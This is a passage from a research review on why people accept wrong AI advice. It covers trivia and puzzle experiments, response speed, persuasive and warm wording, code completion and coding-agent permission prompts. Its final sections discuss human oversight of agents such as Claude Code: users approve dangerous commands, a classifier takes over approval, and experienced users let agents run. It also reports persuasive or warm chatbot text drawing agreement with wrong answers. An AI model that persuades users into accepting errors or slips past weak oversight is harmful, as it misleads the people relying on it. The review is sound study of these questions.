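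They also had less use for the chatbot. With pay and feedback, the break-even point rises from 31% to 53%, because people who follow a wrong answer more often miss a puzzle they would have solved on their own. The chatbot was right only about half the time, so these participants did no better with it (63.3%) than without it (64.2%).

Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered. Feedback alone might have been enough, since it revealed that the chatbot made mistakes. Money alone had no effect in Beck's study, but the bonus there was tiny and uncertain. Better evidence on money without feedback comes from a set of experiments on film trivia.

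### When the right answer is "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether a chatbot makes people less willing to leave a question unanswered when they can't check the answer. Everyone received the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could skip any of them. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong.

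In the first experiment, some participants could ask the live model each question. They declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% for those without the model. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time, participants who could see the model's answers declined 3% of the time, compared with 44% for those who couldn't. In both experiments, declining included blank and nonsensical responses as well as "I don't know".

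The share of correct answers also fell, from 27.5% to 9.2% in the unpaid groups of the three later experiments, so people did not use the AI only for questions they would otherwise have left blank. Some participants may have known the answer and given it up, while others may have asked the AI before trying to remember. Marcoccia and colleagues did not collect answers before showing the advice, so they can't tell these cases apart.

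Even the remaining 9.2% is little evidence that people resisted the chatbot's suggestions. Two of the eighteen recorded replies contained an answer that the scoring rules accept, such as a green turtle, so someone who copied every reply could have scored up to 11% on average. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised the unpaid groups' average rating from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

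The last two experiments differed mainly in whether participants had to request the advice for each question or saw it automatically next to the question. Both had paid and unpaid groups, with and without AI.

| Advice | Payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | None | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| On request | For accuracy | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
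| Displayed | None | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| Displayed | For accuracy | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

Participants did slightly worse when the advice appeared automatically, but the two experiments used different samples, so the automatic display may not have caused the difference. A larger difference was also unlikely, because requiring a click barely reduced how often people saw the advice. Unpaid participants who had to request it did so for 5.3 of the six questions on average.

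The paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only when they were more than 50% sure. They could have avoided any loss by declining every question. By rough arithmetic from the table, people who could request advice lost about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

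Money helped somewhat. In the three experiments that used it, it raised accuracy with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points, and people asked for advice less often. It also led them to decline a little more in the last two experiments, which repeated the payment rule with every question. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this.

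So money can reduce deference slightly even without feedback. The improvement on faulty puzzles in Shaw and Nave's third experiment was about twice as large, which may mean that feedback contributed to the improvement there. The comparison is loose because a motivated person can use reasoning to solve a puzzle about the price of a ball, but not to answer a quiz question about the colour of a turtle. Some paid participants may also have looked the answers up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record.

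Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in declined answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people know when they delegate. Participants couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would fail, and nobody told them after each answer whether it was right. When the researchers tried the same questions on three better-known models, all three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to those models would have had good reason to expect a useful answer. The unpaid participants also faced no penalty for a wrong answer.

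The experiments show that people rarely say "I don't know" when a kind of source that is usually helpful fails without warning. The researchers acknowledge that it remains untested whether people would be as reluctant to say it with an AI that is mostly right. With such an AI, the reluctance would often be justified.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour in their experiments *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a specific task, such as a sum to a calculator, but keep control of the reasoning. They also distinguish it from automation bias, which in their view concerns particular errors, while surrender is "a broader disposition of epistemic dependence".

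The idea is part of a larger theory. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, a division that Daniel Kahneman made famous. Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3, which operates outside the brain and can support the other two or take their place.

Shaw and Nave didn't measure surrender directly, because they didn't record how much participants checked. When a participant opened the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, the researchers counted following that answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. Of these cases, 73.2% were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, participants rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. This method counts people as surrendering even if they read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, and it leaves out people who pasted in a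 right answer without reading it.

People who follow wrong advice that they could have caught with a little arithmetic are also making a commission error, which is a form of automation bias. The students in Skitka's flight simulator followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, although their aid offered no explanations. That rate isn't strictly comparable with the 79.8% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, which excludes everyone who didn't consult the chatbot. Still, explaining the two figures doesn't require a new kind of behaviour.

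The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. Shaw and Nave similarly found more surrender among people who enjoy effortful thinking less, although in their first experiment this trait predicted how often people opened the chat but not what they did afterwards. Trust was a stronger predictor in that experiment. People one standard deviation higher on a trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, while those one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds. *The Decision to Verify* also reports that people who trusted a chatbot more were more accurate when its answers were right and less accurate when they were wrong. These are correlations, but they suggest that trust and lack of skill contributed to the errors, along with a wish to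 save effort.

Similar remedies also reduce automation bias. Marcoccia and colleagues compare their payments with earlier work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who reduced people's over-reliance on an automated aid by holding them accountable for accuracy.

In a May 2026 commentary written with help from the chatbot Claude, Shimabukuro objects that the theory makes no prediction that would distinguish surrender from automation bias. This is a fair criticism of the experiments. Shaw and Nave say surrender goes further because the user stops deliberating altogether, but to show this they would need to record what people do between reading an answer and accepting it. It would help to time each step, log requests for an explanation or record participants' own first answers.

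Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) raise a broader philosophical objection in *Before You Think*. They argue that surrender is ordinary *epistemic deference*, as when people accept a doctor's diagnosis without understanding the reasoning. They expect that a confident human adviser giving the same answers would have produced much the same results. They also see a contradiction in the theory, which treats AI as a system of the user's own mind even though surrendering means yielding to something outside oneself.

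Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and they are defending a rival theory, in which AI is a "System 0" that filters what people see before they start to think. One piece of evidence they cite for this theory is in tension with their objection. In experiments by Glickman and Sharot, contact with a biased AI amplified people's own biases more than contact with other people did. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues take this as a sign of something beyond deference. If they are right, a human adviser might not have produced the same results in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

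Other comparisons of human and AI advice give the deference view some support. Investors in Musso and Kappes's experiments gave advice from an AI as much weight as advice from a person. In the donation experiment by Maier, Cheung and colleagues, AI advisers shared more facts than human ones and justified their recommendations more often, but donations did not differ. But a donation decision has no right answer, so that experiment can't show whether people accept more errors from an AI than from a person.

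Education research offers evidence on the other side. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to a decline in the mathematical knowledge that students retain. It says calculators and search engines brought large gains in efficiency without such a decline. The paper attributes the difference to surrender, arguing that a calculator leaves the reasoning to the student while a chatbot can take it over. That is a sensible reason to distinguish handing over a sum from handing over a whole problem, but it doesn't distinguish surrender from deference to a person, since a student who copies a classmate's homework also learns little.

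The closest Shaw and Nave have come to a reply was two months before the philosophers' paper, in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026). Asked whether people surrender to human experts in the same way, Nave said AI is special because it is easy to use, always available and never tired. Shaw added that a doctor or lawyer is an expert in one field, while people can take almost any question to a chatbot, and far more easily. Both answers describe a difference of degree, which is also how Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues see it. That difference can still matter a great deal, because few people consult a lawyer many times a day.

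Nave also said in the call that it makes sense to surrender to an AI when it is right. Users can't know in advance whether it is, so they have to go by how often such tools are right in general. The participants knew they were using ChatGPT, and most people's experience would suggest that it can handle a short puzzle. If someone thinks an error is unlikely and has nothing to lose from one, accepting the answer is ordinary reliance on a usually good source.

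Shaw and Nave designed their third experiment partly to test this explanation. They reasoned that if people defer because they think the AI is accurate, feedback that exposes its errors should make them defer less. With feedback, the catch rate more than doubled, but people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong still followed it more than half the time. They had little chance to learn, though. The chatbot was available on six puzzles, was wrong on about half of them, and was opened about half the time, so a typical participant would have seen it fail only once or twice. A few dozen puzzles with feedback would show whether people keep following a chatbot they have good reason to distrust. Giving a second group the same answers from a supposed human expert would show whether people defer this way only to AI.

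## What speed and fluent wording add

The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments gave a short explanation with every answer, right or wrong, so the experiments can't show how many wrong answers people would have accepted from a slower or less fluent adviser. To find out, researchers have to keep the content the same and change only the speed or the wording.

A quick answer, a hurried user and a persuasive text are different things. A quick answer doesn't hurry the user, who can still take as long as they like to read it. When there is a deadline, speed may even help. Someone with 30 seconds for a question has 28 left to check an answer that arrives in 2 seconds, but only 10 if it takes 20. A text can be persuasive because it is long, friendly or well argued, however fast it appears.

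### Two predictions about quick answers

A quick answer may reduce scrutiny because it leaves people no time to form their own view first. Someone who waits 20 seconds may already have a rough answer in mind, and comparing an answer with one's own is easier than checking it without one. But a slow answer could also reduce scrutiny, because it looks more carefully worked out and so people trust it more. People judge human work this way. In an experiment by Kruger and colleagues, participants rated a painting more highly if they believed the artist had spent longer on it.

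*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In one study, 200 participants saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, each with the time it had supposedly taken, either 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They picked three predictions and earned a small bonus for each that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices.

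Most participants in another of the studies thought prediction was easy for an algorithm and hard for a person, which may be why slowness counted against the algorithm. When Efendić and colleagues described a prediction as very difficult, participants rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones, averaging across human and algorithmic sources. But participants read about the delays rather than experiencing them, and the studies measured trust, not whether anyone caught a mistake.

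In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 participants a chatbot for writing or advice tasks and delayed the first word of each reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. Neither their stated trust in the information nor how often they copied the chatbot's text differed reliably between delays. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about three in ten took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. In interviews for *Watching AI Think* (2026), people also read a chatbot's visible "thinking" time as effort, and some said it made them more inclined to accept its suggestions.

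In a spoken conversation, the same delay may look like a fault. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that people found virtual characters less competent as the delay rose from 1.5 to 6.5 seconds. This fits the idea that people forgive a wait when they think the task is hard. A laboratory experiment by Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues, *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion* (2023), fits it less well. Its 116 student participants showed less algorithm aversion when responses took longer, whether the task called for quick intuition or slow thought.

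### The same words, streamed or all at once

Chatbots usually show an answer word by word as they produce it, and this has a much larger effect on people's opinions than a few seconds' delay. The evidence comes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. When a model had already answered a question, the site sometimes chose at random whether to generate a new answer or reuse a stored one. Stored answers appeared in full in about 0.3 seconds, while new ones typically took 4.3 seconds to finish.

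Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, analysed 1,005 votes in which visitors picked a winner. Reusing a stored answer cut its chance of winning by about 26 percentage points. The 265 texts that received votes both ways won 57% of their votes when visitors watched the text appear and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors were 7 percentage points more likely to call the instant version incorrect.

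The experiment shows that people can trust a text less because it came too quickly, the opposite of what the site's designers expected. The words were the same in both versions, so a visitor who called only the instant one incorrect was not reacting to an error in it, and the result is not evidence of better scrutiny. Many of the questions were also very simple, such as the capital of France. Part of the penalty probably came from the contrast with a rival answer still appearing beside the instant one, because the penalty in visitors' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was smaller when both answers were instant.

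Once an answer had begun to appear on the screen, visitors gave it no detectable extra credit for taking longer. Chen and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points for each doubling of the wait. Each doubling did make visitors less likely to ask a second question, by about 1.3 points from a base of 22%. Asking again is one way to check an answer, so a slow chatbot may discourage some checking by making each question take longer.

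### Wrong advice at different speeds

Very few experiments have measured how an AI's speed affects how often people catch its mistakes. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, had 17 people watch a virtual landscape from a drone and classify objects on the ground as targets or non-targets. An AI marked each object in red or blue to show its classification. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time with a fast AI and 61.1% with a slow one. When it was right, the figures were 87.1% and 90.3%.

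Baker and colleagues say that the fast AI caused "blind compliance", but someone who followed every cue would have scored zero when the AI was wrong. The comparison also mixes speed with quality, because the fast AI was less accurate. People usually follow a more accurate adviser more often, so the difference in quality might have hidden part of the effect of speed. It might also have produced the effect, for instance if the slow AI's errors were easier to spot. An 11-point gap among 17 people justifies a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence that speed increases compliance.

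In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of an algorithm's speed separately from its quality. When algorithms responded slowly on simple visual recognition tasks, participants followed good ones more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, people said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own estimate with the algorithm's. This is the best support for the idea that a quick answer keeps users from forming their own view.

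Slowing down a good tool may not help people catch its occasional errors. Telling a bad algorithm from a good one is different from spotting the one bad answer in twenty. If people follow a good algorithm more when it is slow, they may follow its rare mistakes more too. A wait also helps only if people use it to think. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing low-trust users an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the advice did not make their final decisions more accurate, but a forced pause after the advice helped high-trust users.

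### Users in a hurry

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) put users under time pressure but did not vary the AI's speed. Participants played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of rules to the aliens' symptoms. Some saw the AI's recommendation immediately, while others had to give their own answer first.

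Swaroop and colleagues ran an experiment with 316 people, half of whom worked against a timer. Under time pressure, people over-relied more on advice they saw before answering than on advice they saw after giving their own answer. The researchers did not see this difference among people without a timer. An earlier experiment with 159 people, which switched the timer on and off, gave mixed results. People who had already worked against the timer behaved much the same once it was gone, so people may keep rushing after a deadline is removed.

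Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit, by contrast, did not reliably make people follow more wrong answers. The two results are compatible if people's reliance on the AI depends on how much time it saves them. Participants in the alien-doctor experiment could accept the recommendation at once, while Shaw and Nave's had to spend part of their 30 seconds asking for it. A deadline is therefore likely to do the most harm when the suggestion is already on the screen.

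### Easy reading and truth

*Processing fluency* is the ease with which a person takes in information. People tend to judge statements truer when they are easy to read. In 1999, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often.

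This habit is often reasonable. Familiar statements are easier to read, and a statement people have seen many times is more likely to be true than one made up on the spot. Clear writing can also be a sign that the writer understands the subject. Language models weaken both connections because they can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. Readers who have learned from years of human writing to treat unclear prose as a sign of confused thinking lose a useful warning.

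Researchers have barely tested whether fluent wording makes people less likely to check AI text. The closest studies varied how the text appeared. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2025) that showed the same AI-written texts at different speeds. Readers rated the quality slightly higher when the text appeared a little faster than normal reading pace, which was also the speed they found most comfortable. In a study by Jin and Gong (2026), people accepted AI replies more readily when they appeared word by word instead of line by line, although the effect was smaller when people needed to understand the content. Both results are consistent with processing fluency, but the moving text may also have held people's attention better. Neither study shows how many errors readers would have caught in clumsier sentences.

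### Explanations, warmth and rhetoric

There is more evidence on convincing text. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate how accurate a language model is when they read its explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in its answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. This result concerns confidence, and people who feel more confident can still check the answers.

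In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured the decisions of 320 participants, who judged whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. A quarter saw only the AI's prediction. The others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The three styles had similar word counts and reading levels, so differences in decisions between them would reflect persuasion more than length or ease of reading.

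Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They made no reliable difference to accuracy, however persuasive they were. In further analyses that Marusich and colleagues had not planned in advance, the more persuasive styles seemed to make people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right. This feedback, which few users of a real tool get, may have limited the harm.

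An explanation that makes people accept more AI advice, both right and wrong, can still improve their decisions overall. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants using one version of the interface caught 43.8% of the AI's errors and rejected 32.2% of its correct advice. With a richer version, they caught 35.4% of the errors but rejected only 22.6% of the correct advice. The AI was right three times in four, so in every hundred decisions, participants using the richer version lost roughly 2 correct ones by missing more errors and gained roughly 7 by accepting more correct advice.

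The source of supporting text can greatly affect how well people judge AI answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three groups, 162 people in all, who judged AI answers that were right 70% of the time. Two groups could consult source documents or passages from them, while the third read supporting text from a language model. The third group accepted well over 70% of the answers and was much worse at judging the wrong ones. But the groups had different information, since a source document can contradict a wrong answer, while a model's supporting text may repeat the mistake more fluently. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of having something independent to check against than for the effect of wording.

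*The Decision to Verify* varied a chatbot's tone while keeping the facts the same. In the study, 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was either warm or neutral and that was wrong on three of them. They could also search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded what they visited. People with the warm chatbot agreed more often with its wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and some people checked everything while others checked nothing. Warmth may therefore sway people who are still unsure more than it stops people from checking. The paper also cites Anderl and colleagues (2024), who found that a conversational format made information seem more credible than static text and made its errors harder to spot.

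*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of giving advice on whether a claim was true. The 98 participants judged 40 claims and could ask for advice after giving a first answer. Accuracy improved most when the advice presented the key evidence directly or through step-by-step reasoning. Participants preferred a style that offered plausible but only loosely related context, so people may not prefer the advice that helps them most.

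People improved slightly even after deliberately misleading advice, perhaps because those who noticed something odd looked at the claim again. But Sabouri and colleagues used each style for only five claims, the same five for everyone. The differences between styles may therefore come from the claims or the content of the advice, and the researchers call the study exploratory.

### The size of the decline

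None of these experiments shows how scrutiny changes as differences in speed or fluency grow. Tan's participants gave different ratings for waits of 2 and 9 seconds but similar ratings for 9 and 20, but they were rating thoughtfulness, which doesn't measure scrutiny. The compar:IA data include waits of every length, and most of the drop in follow-up questions came in the slowest fifth, but only some follow-up questions are checks. Marusich's team used three strengths of persuasion, which participants may not have experienced as evenly spaced. It is therefore unknown how much the catch rate falls, if at all, and whether any fall is gradual or happens only past some threshold.

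An experiment to measure the effect of delay would give everyone the same answers, with the same planted errors, and randomly assign each person a delay of 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds. After the delay, the text would appear at the same pace for everyone, and nobody would have a deadline. The researchers would record the catch rate, the false rejection rate and how long people spent on each answer after it appeared. People in a few separate groups would write down their own answers before seeing the AI's, to show how often people give up a correct view. These groups would have to be separate because writing an answer first could remove the effect being measured.

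To test fluency, the researchers would write several versions of each answer that make the same claims at the same length and with the same stated confidence. Other readers would first rate how easy each version is to read, to measure how much the versions differ in fluency. Half of the participants would have a timer, which would separate the effect of haste from the effects of speed and wording.

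Such an experiment would have to be large. Researchers would need roughly 1,560 judgements of wrong answers at each delay to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 45% between two delays. If each person saw four wrong answers, that would mean about 390 people per delay, or more than 2,700 for all seven delays. The number needed would be somewhat higher, because someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the next.

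## Code completion and coding agents

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to judge no more than a few dozen items. Programmers can see that many AI suggestions in ten minutes, and their software can log each one they accept. These logs are plentiful but hard to interpret, because they rarely show whether the programmer checked a suggestion or whether it was correct.

### Accepting a line of code

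GitHub Copilot was one of the first widely used tools for AI code completion. Whenever programmers paused while typing, it suggested anything from the rest of the line to a whole function. They could accept a suggestion by pressing Tab once. Dismissing it was just as easy, but they then had to write the code themselves, much as some of Beck's participants had to type the right figure after rejecting a wrong one.

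In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers working on short coding tasks with Copilot. Straight afterwards, each programmer watched their recording and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. On average, they spent 22.4% of the session thinking about and verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code.

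The average participant saw about 49 suggestions in 12 minutes, or one every 15 seconds. The 22.4% of the session spent checking them works out to roughly three to four seconds for each suggestion shown. Programmers ignored many suggestions altogether, so they spent somewhat longer on the ones they considered.

Programmers did some of their checking after pressing Tab to accept a suggestion. Participants reported putting off thinking about a suggestion 61 times, and they accepted nearly everything they saw at those moments. Sometimes they wanted to read the code in the editor's usual colours instead of grey. In other cases the suggestion made no sense on its own. Copilot suggested one programmer's statistical model a line at a time, and an early line called a function that Copilot suggested only later, so the programmer couldn't judge that line until the rest appeared.

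Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without verifying first, compared with 18% of those they had verified beforehand. About half the time, they verified an unread suggestion immediately after accepting it. Including this later verification raised the average time spent verifying such suggestions from 3.3 to 15.2 seconds, so a log that stops timing when the user presses Tab would miss nearly four fifths of that time.

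### Why acceptance rates say little

Companies often judge completion tools by their acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. In Mozannar's study it was 34% overall and ranged from 14% to 61% between participants. A programmer with a low rate isn't necessarily careful, because rejecting a suggestion may involve no judgement. Participants accepted only about 11% of the suggestions that appeared while they were writing instructions for Copilot, probably because they wanted to finish their own sentence.

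A programmer's acceptance rate for code suggestions doesn't show whether they checked them. Suppose two programmers each accept 34 suggestions out of 100. One reads all 100 and keeps the good ones. The other keeps typing through 66 of them and presses Tab to accept the rest, without reading any.

Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how much accepted code is still in the file after, say, ten minutes. This would no longer count suggestions that people accept only to look at and then delete, but it would still count wrong lines that nobody has noticed. Measuring how often people catch errors requires knowing which suggestions were wrong, which the study did not assess.

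The acceptance rate may be a better guide to how people feel about the tool. Mozannar and colleagues cite a survey by Ziegler and colleagues of more than 2,000 Copilot users, in which people with higher acceptance rates tended to feel more productive.

### Less secure code and more confidence

Security flaws are hard to notice because insecure code usually produces the right result until someone attacks it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks, each with a security risk. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web.

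The share of participants who wrote a fully secure solution was lower with the assistant on four of the tasks:

| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a person to a database | 36% | 50% |

Results on the fifth task, in the language C, were mixed. In the database task, 12 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote code that would let an attacker take control of the database by typing commands into the name field, compared with one of the 14 people without it.

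The comparison group was so small that each participant accounts for seven percentage points in its results. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and controlled for experience and security training, the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). After they corrected for running several tests, none of the five tasks showed a reliable difference on its own.

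People with the assistant nonetheless rated their answers as more secure, on average, in every task. Those who wrote insecure code tended to trust the assistant more than those who wrote secure code did. This may mean that trust led people to check less, or that people who knew about security could see the assistant's faults and so trusted it less. Knowledge does seem to have mattered, since in the database task participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their code, compared with 7% for those with it.

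Some participants checked the AI's code, but not for security. One received code for signing a message, worked out from an error that a line was missing, and added it. The participant then wrote tests, which the code passed, and submitted an insecure answer. The participant had made an effort to check, but the tests covered whether the code produced a signature, and finding the flaw would have required knowing what makes a signature safe.

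Other early results were less alarming. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with an AI assistant produced only about 10% more security bugs than people without one. It also describes a 2023 repeat of an earlier test of AI suggestions, in which the share that were insecure fell from 36.5% to 27.3%. All of these results concern tools several generations old. The size of the security problem will have changed since then, but there is less reason to think people have become better at noticing flaws that don't stop a program from working.

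### Time saved and time that feels saved

Convenience is partly a feeling, and that feeling can badly mislead programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on large software projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task.

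Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. At that rate, a job that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, and a developer with the average belief would think AI had saved about 18 minutes.

These developers forecast fairly accurately which tasks would take longer, both with and without AI, so they were not simply poor judges of time. But a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which people may easily mistake for taking less time. Becker and colleagues could not establish how much this mattered.

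Little in the trial suggests that developers accepted code unchecked. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, most said they made major changes to its code, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. That effort helps explain why AI slowed them down. The trial shows that believing a tool saves time can be enough to keep people using it, even when it slows them down. It does not show that this belief makes people check less, although it gives them little reason to reconsider how they use the tool.

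The slowdown is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI than without it (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so either result could be due to chance.

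METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. AI would probably have helped most with the missing tasks, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely to be larger.

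One developer, describing this reluctance, compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People who feel this way have a strong motive to keep using the tool whether or not it saves time, though by early 2026 it may well have done so.

Self-reported gains have become very large. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The gap makes sense if AI leads people to do quick but not very important tasks, such as building an interactive chart the project didn't need.

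METR has doubts even about the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. None of this evidence measures the actual gain, so the size of the present gap between reported and actual gains is unknown.

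### Approving an agent's actions

A *coding agent* is an AI tool that carries out a task in many steps. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and tries again when something fails. As with a completion tool, the user has to judge the finished code. They also have to judge what the agent does along the way, because a command can delete data or send a password to a stranger without leaving any trace in the code.

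Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer, which took work to set up, or by switching off permission checks entirely, which was dangerous.

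Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and the company takes this as a sign that reviewing them can become a habit. But like the acceptance rate for code completion, a high approval rate doesn't establish that users are approving without checking. If 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

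Hyrax, a software company, reports on its blog that people in Anthropic's comparison blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). An automatic classifier, which judges commands in the user's place, blocked 937 (89%). The share that people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Hyrax calls this a precise measure of approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only some of the misses, because people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may already have been in the habit of clicking to approve, or they may not have recognised the danger, since a harmful command can look much like a routine one. The later fall in the catch rate could also reflect differences between people who had long sessions and people who had short ones. Catch rates alone can't show which reviewer is better, and Anthropic had a commercial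 interest in the comparison because it was about to replace most manual approval with the classifier.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, and infers that they read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. That may be right, but users can reject a safe plan because they wanted something else, so the two rejection rates don't measure the same kind of judgement. Users also have more to gain from reading a plan than a prompt, since one correction can prevent an hour of misdirected work.

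Clicking through the prompts can be reasonable. Suppose one command in a thousand would destroy a day's work, and the user has a 17% chance of recognising it. By the inequality from the start of this report, checking a prompt then saves about five seconds on average, roughly the time it takes to read one. A user with an 80% chance of recognising such a command saves about 23 seconds per check. An expert can therefore have good reason to read a prompt that is hardly worth a beginner's time.

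Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, reports that Anthropic made automatic approval the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers from August 14, 2026. In this mode the agent asks for approval less often and the classifier does most of the checking. Anthropic says that business users who adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a project), which means more code for someone to review.

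### Letting the agent run

Many users had stopped approving each step before the default changed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study of usage, reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

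One interpretation is that users become less careful. They check each action at first, find nothing wrong for weeks, and then switch the checks off. On this view, the extra interruptions make little difference. The Decoder, a technology news site, leans toward this interpretation, writing in a heading that experienced users give the agent more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

Experienced users interrupt the agent nearly twice as often as less experienced ones, which Anthropic interprets as a change in how they supervise. Someone who approves every action beforehand has little need to interrupt because they can reject an action before it happens, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and step in. If experienced users had merely stopped caring, we would expect them to interrupt less often.

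The usage data aren't enough to tell which of these readings is right, because they show how often users stopped the agent but not how often users should have. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who give up after ten, and they may set the agent harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption may also have nothing to do with an error, for example when the user has thought of something to add.

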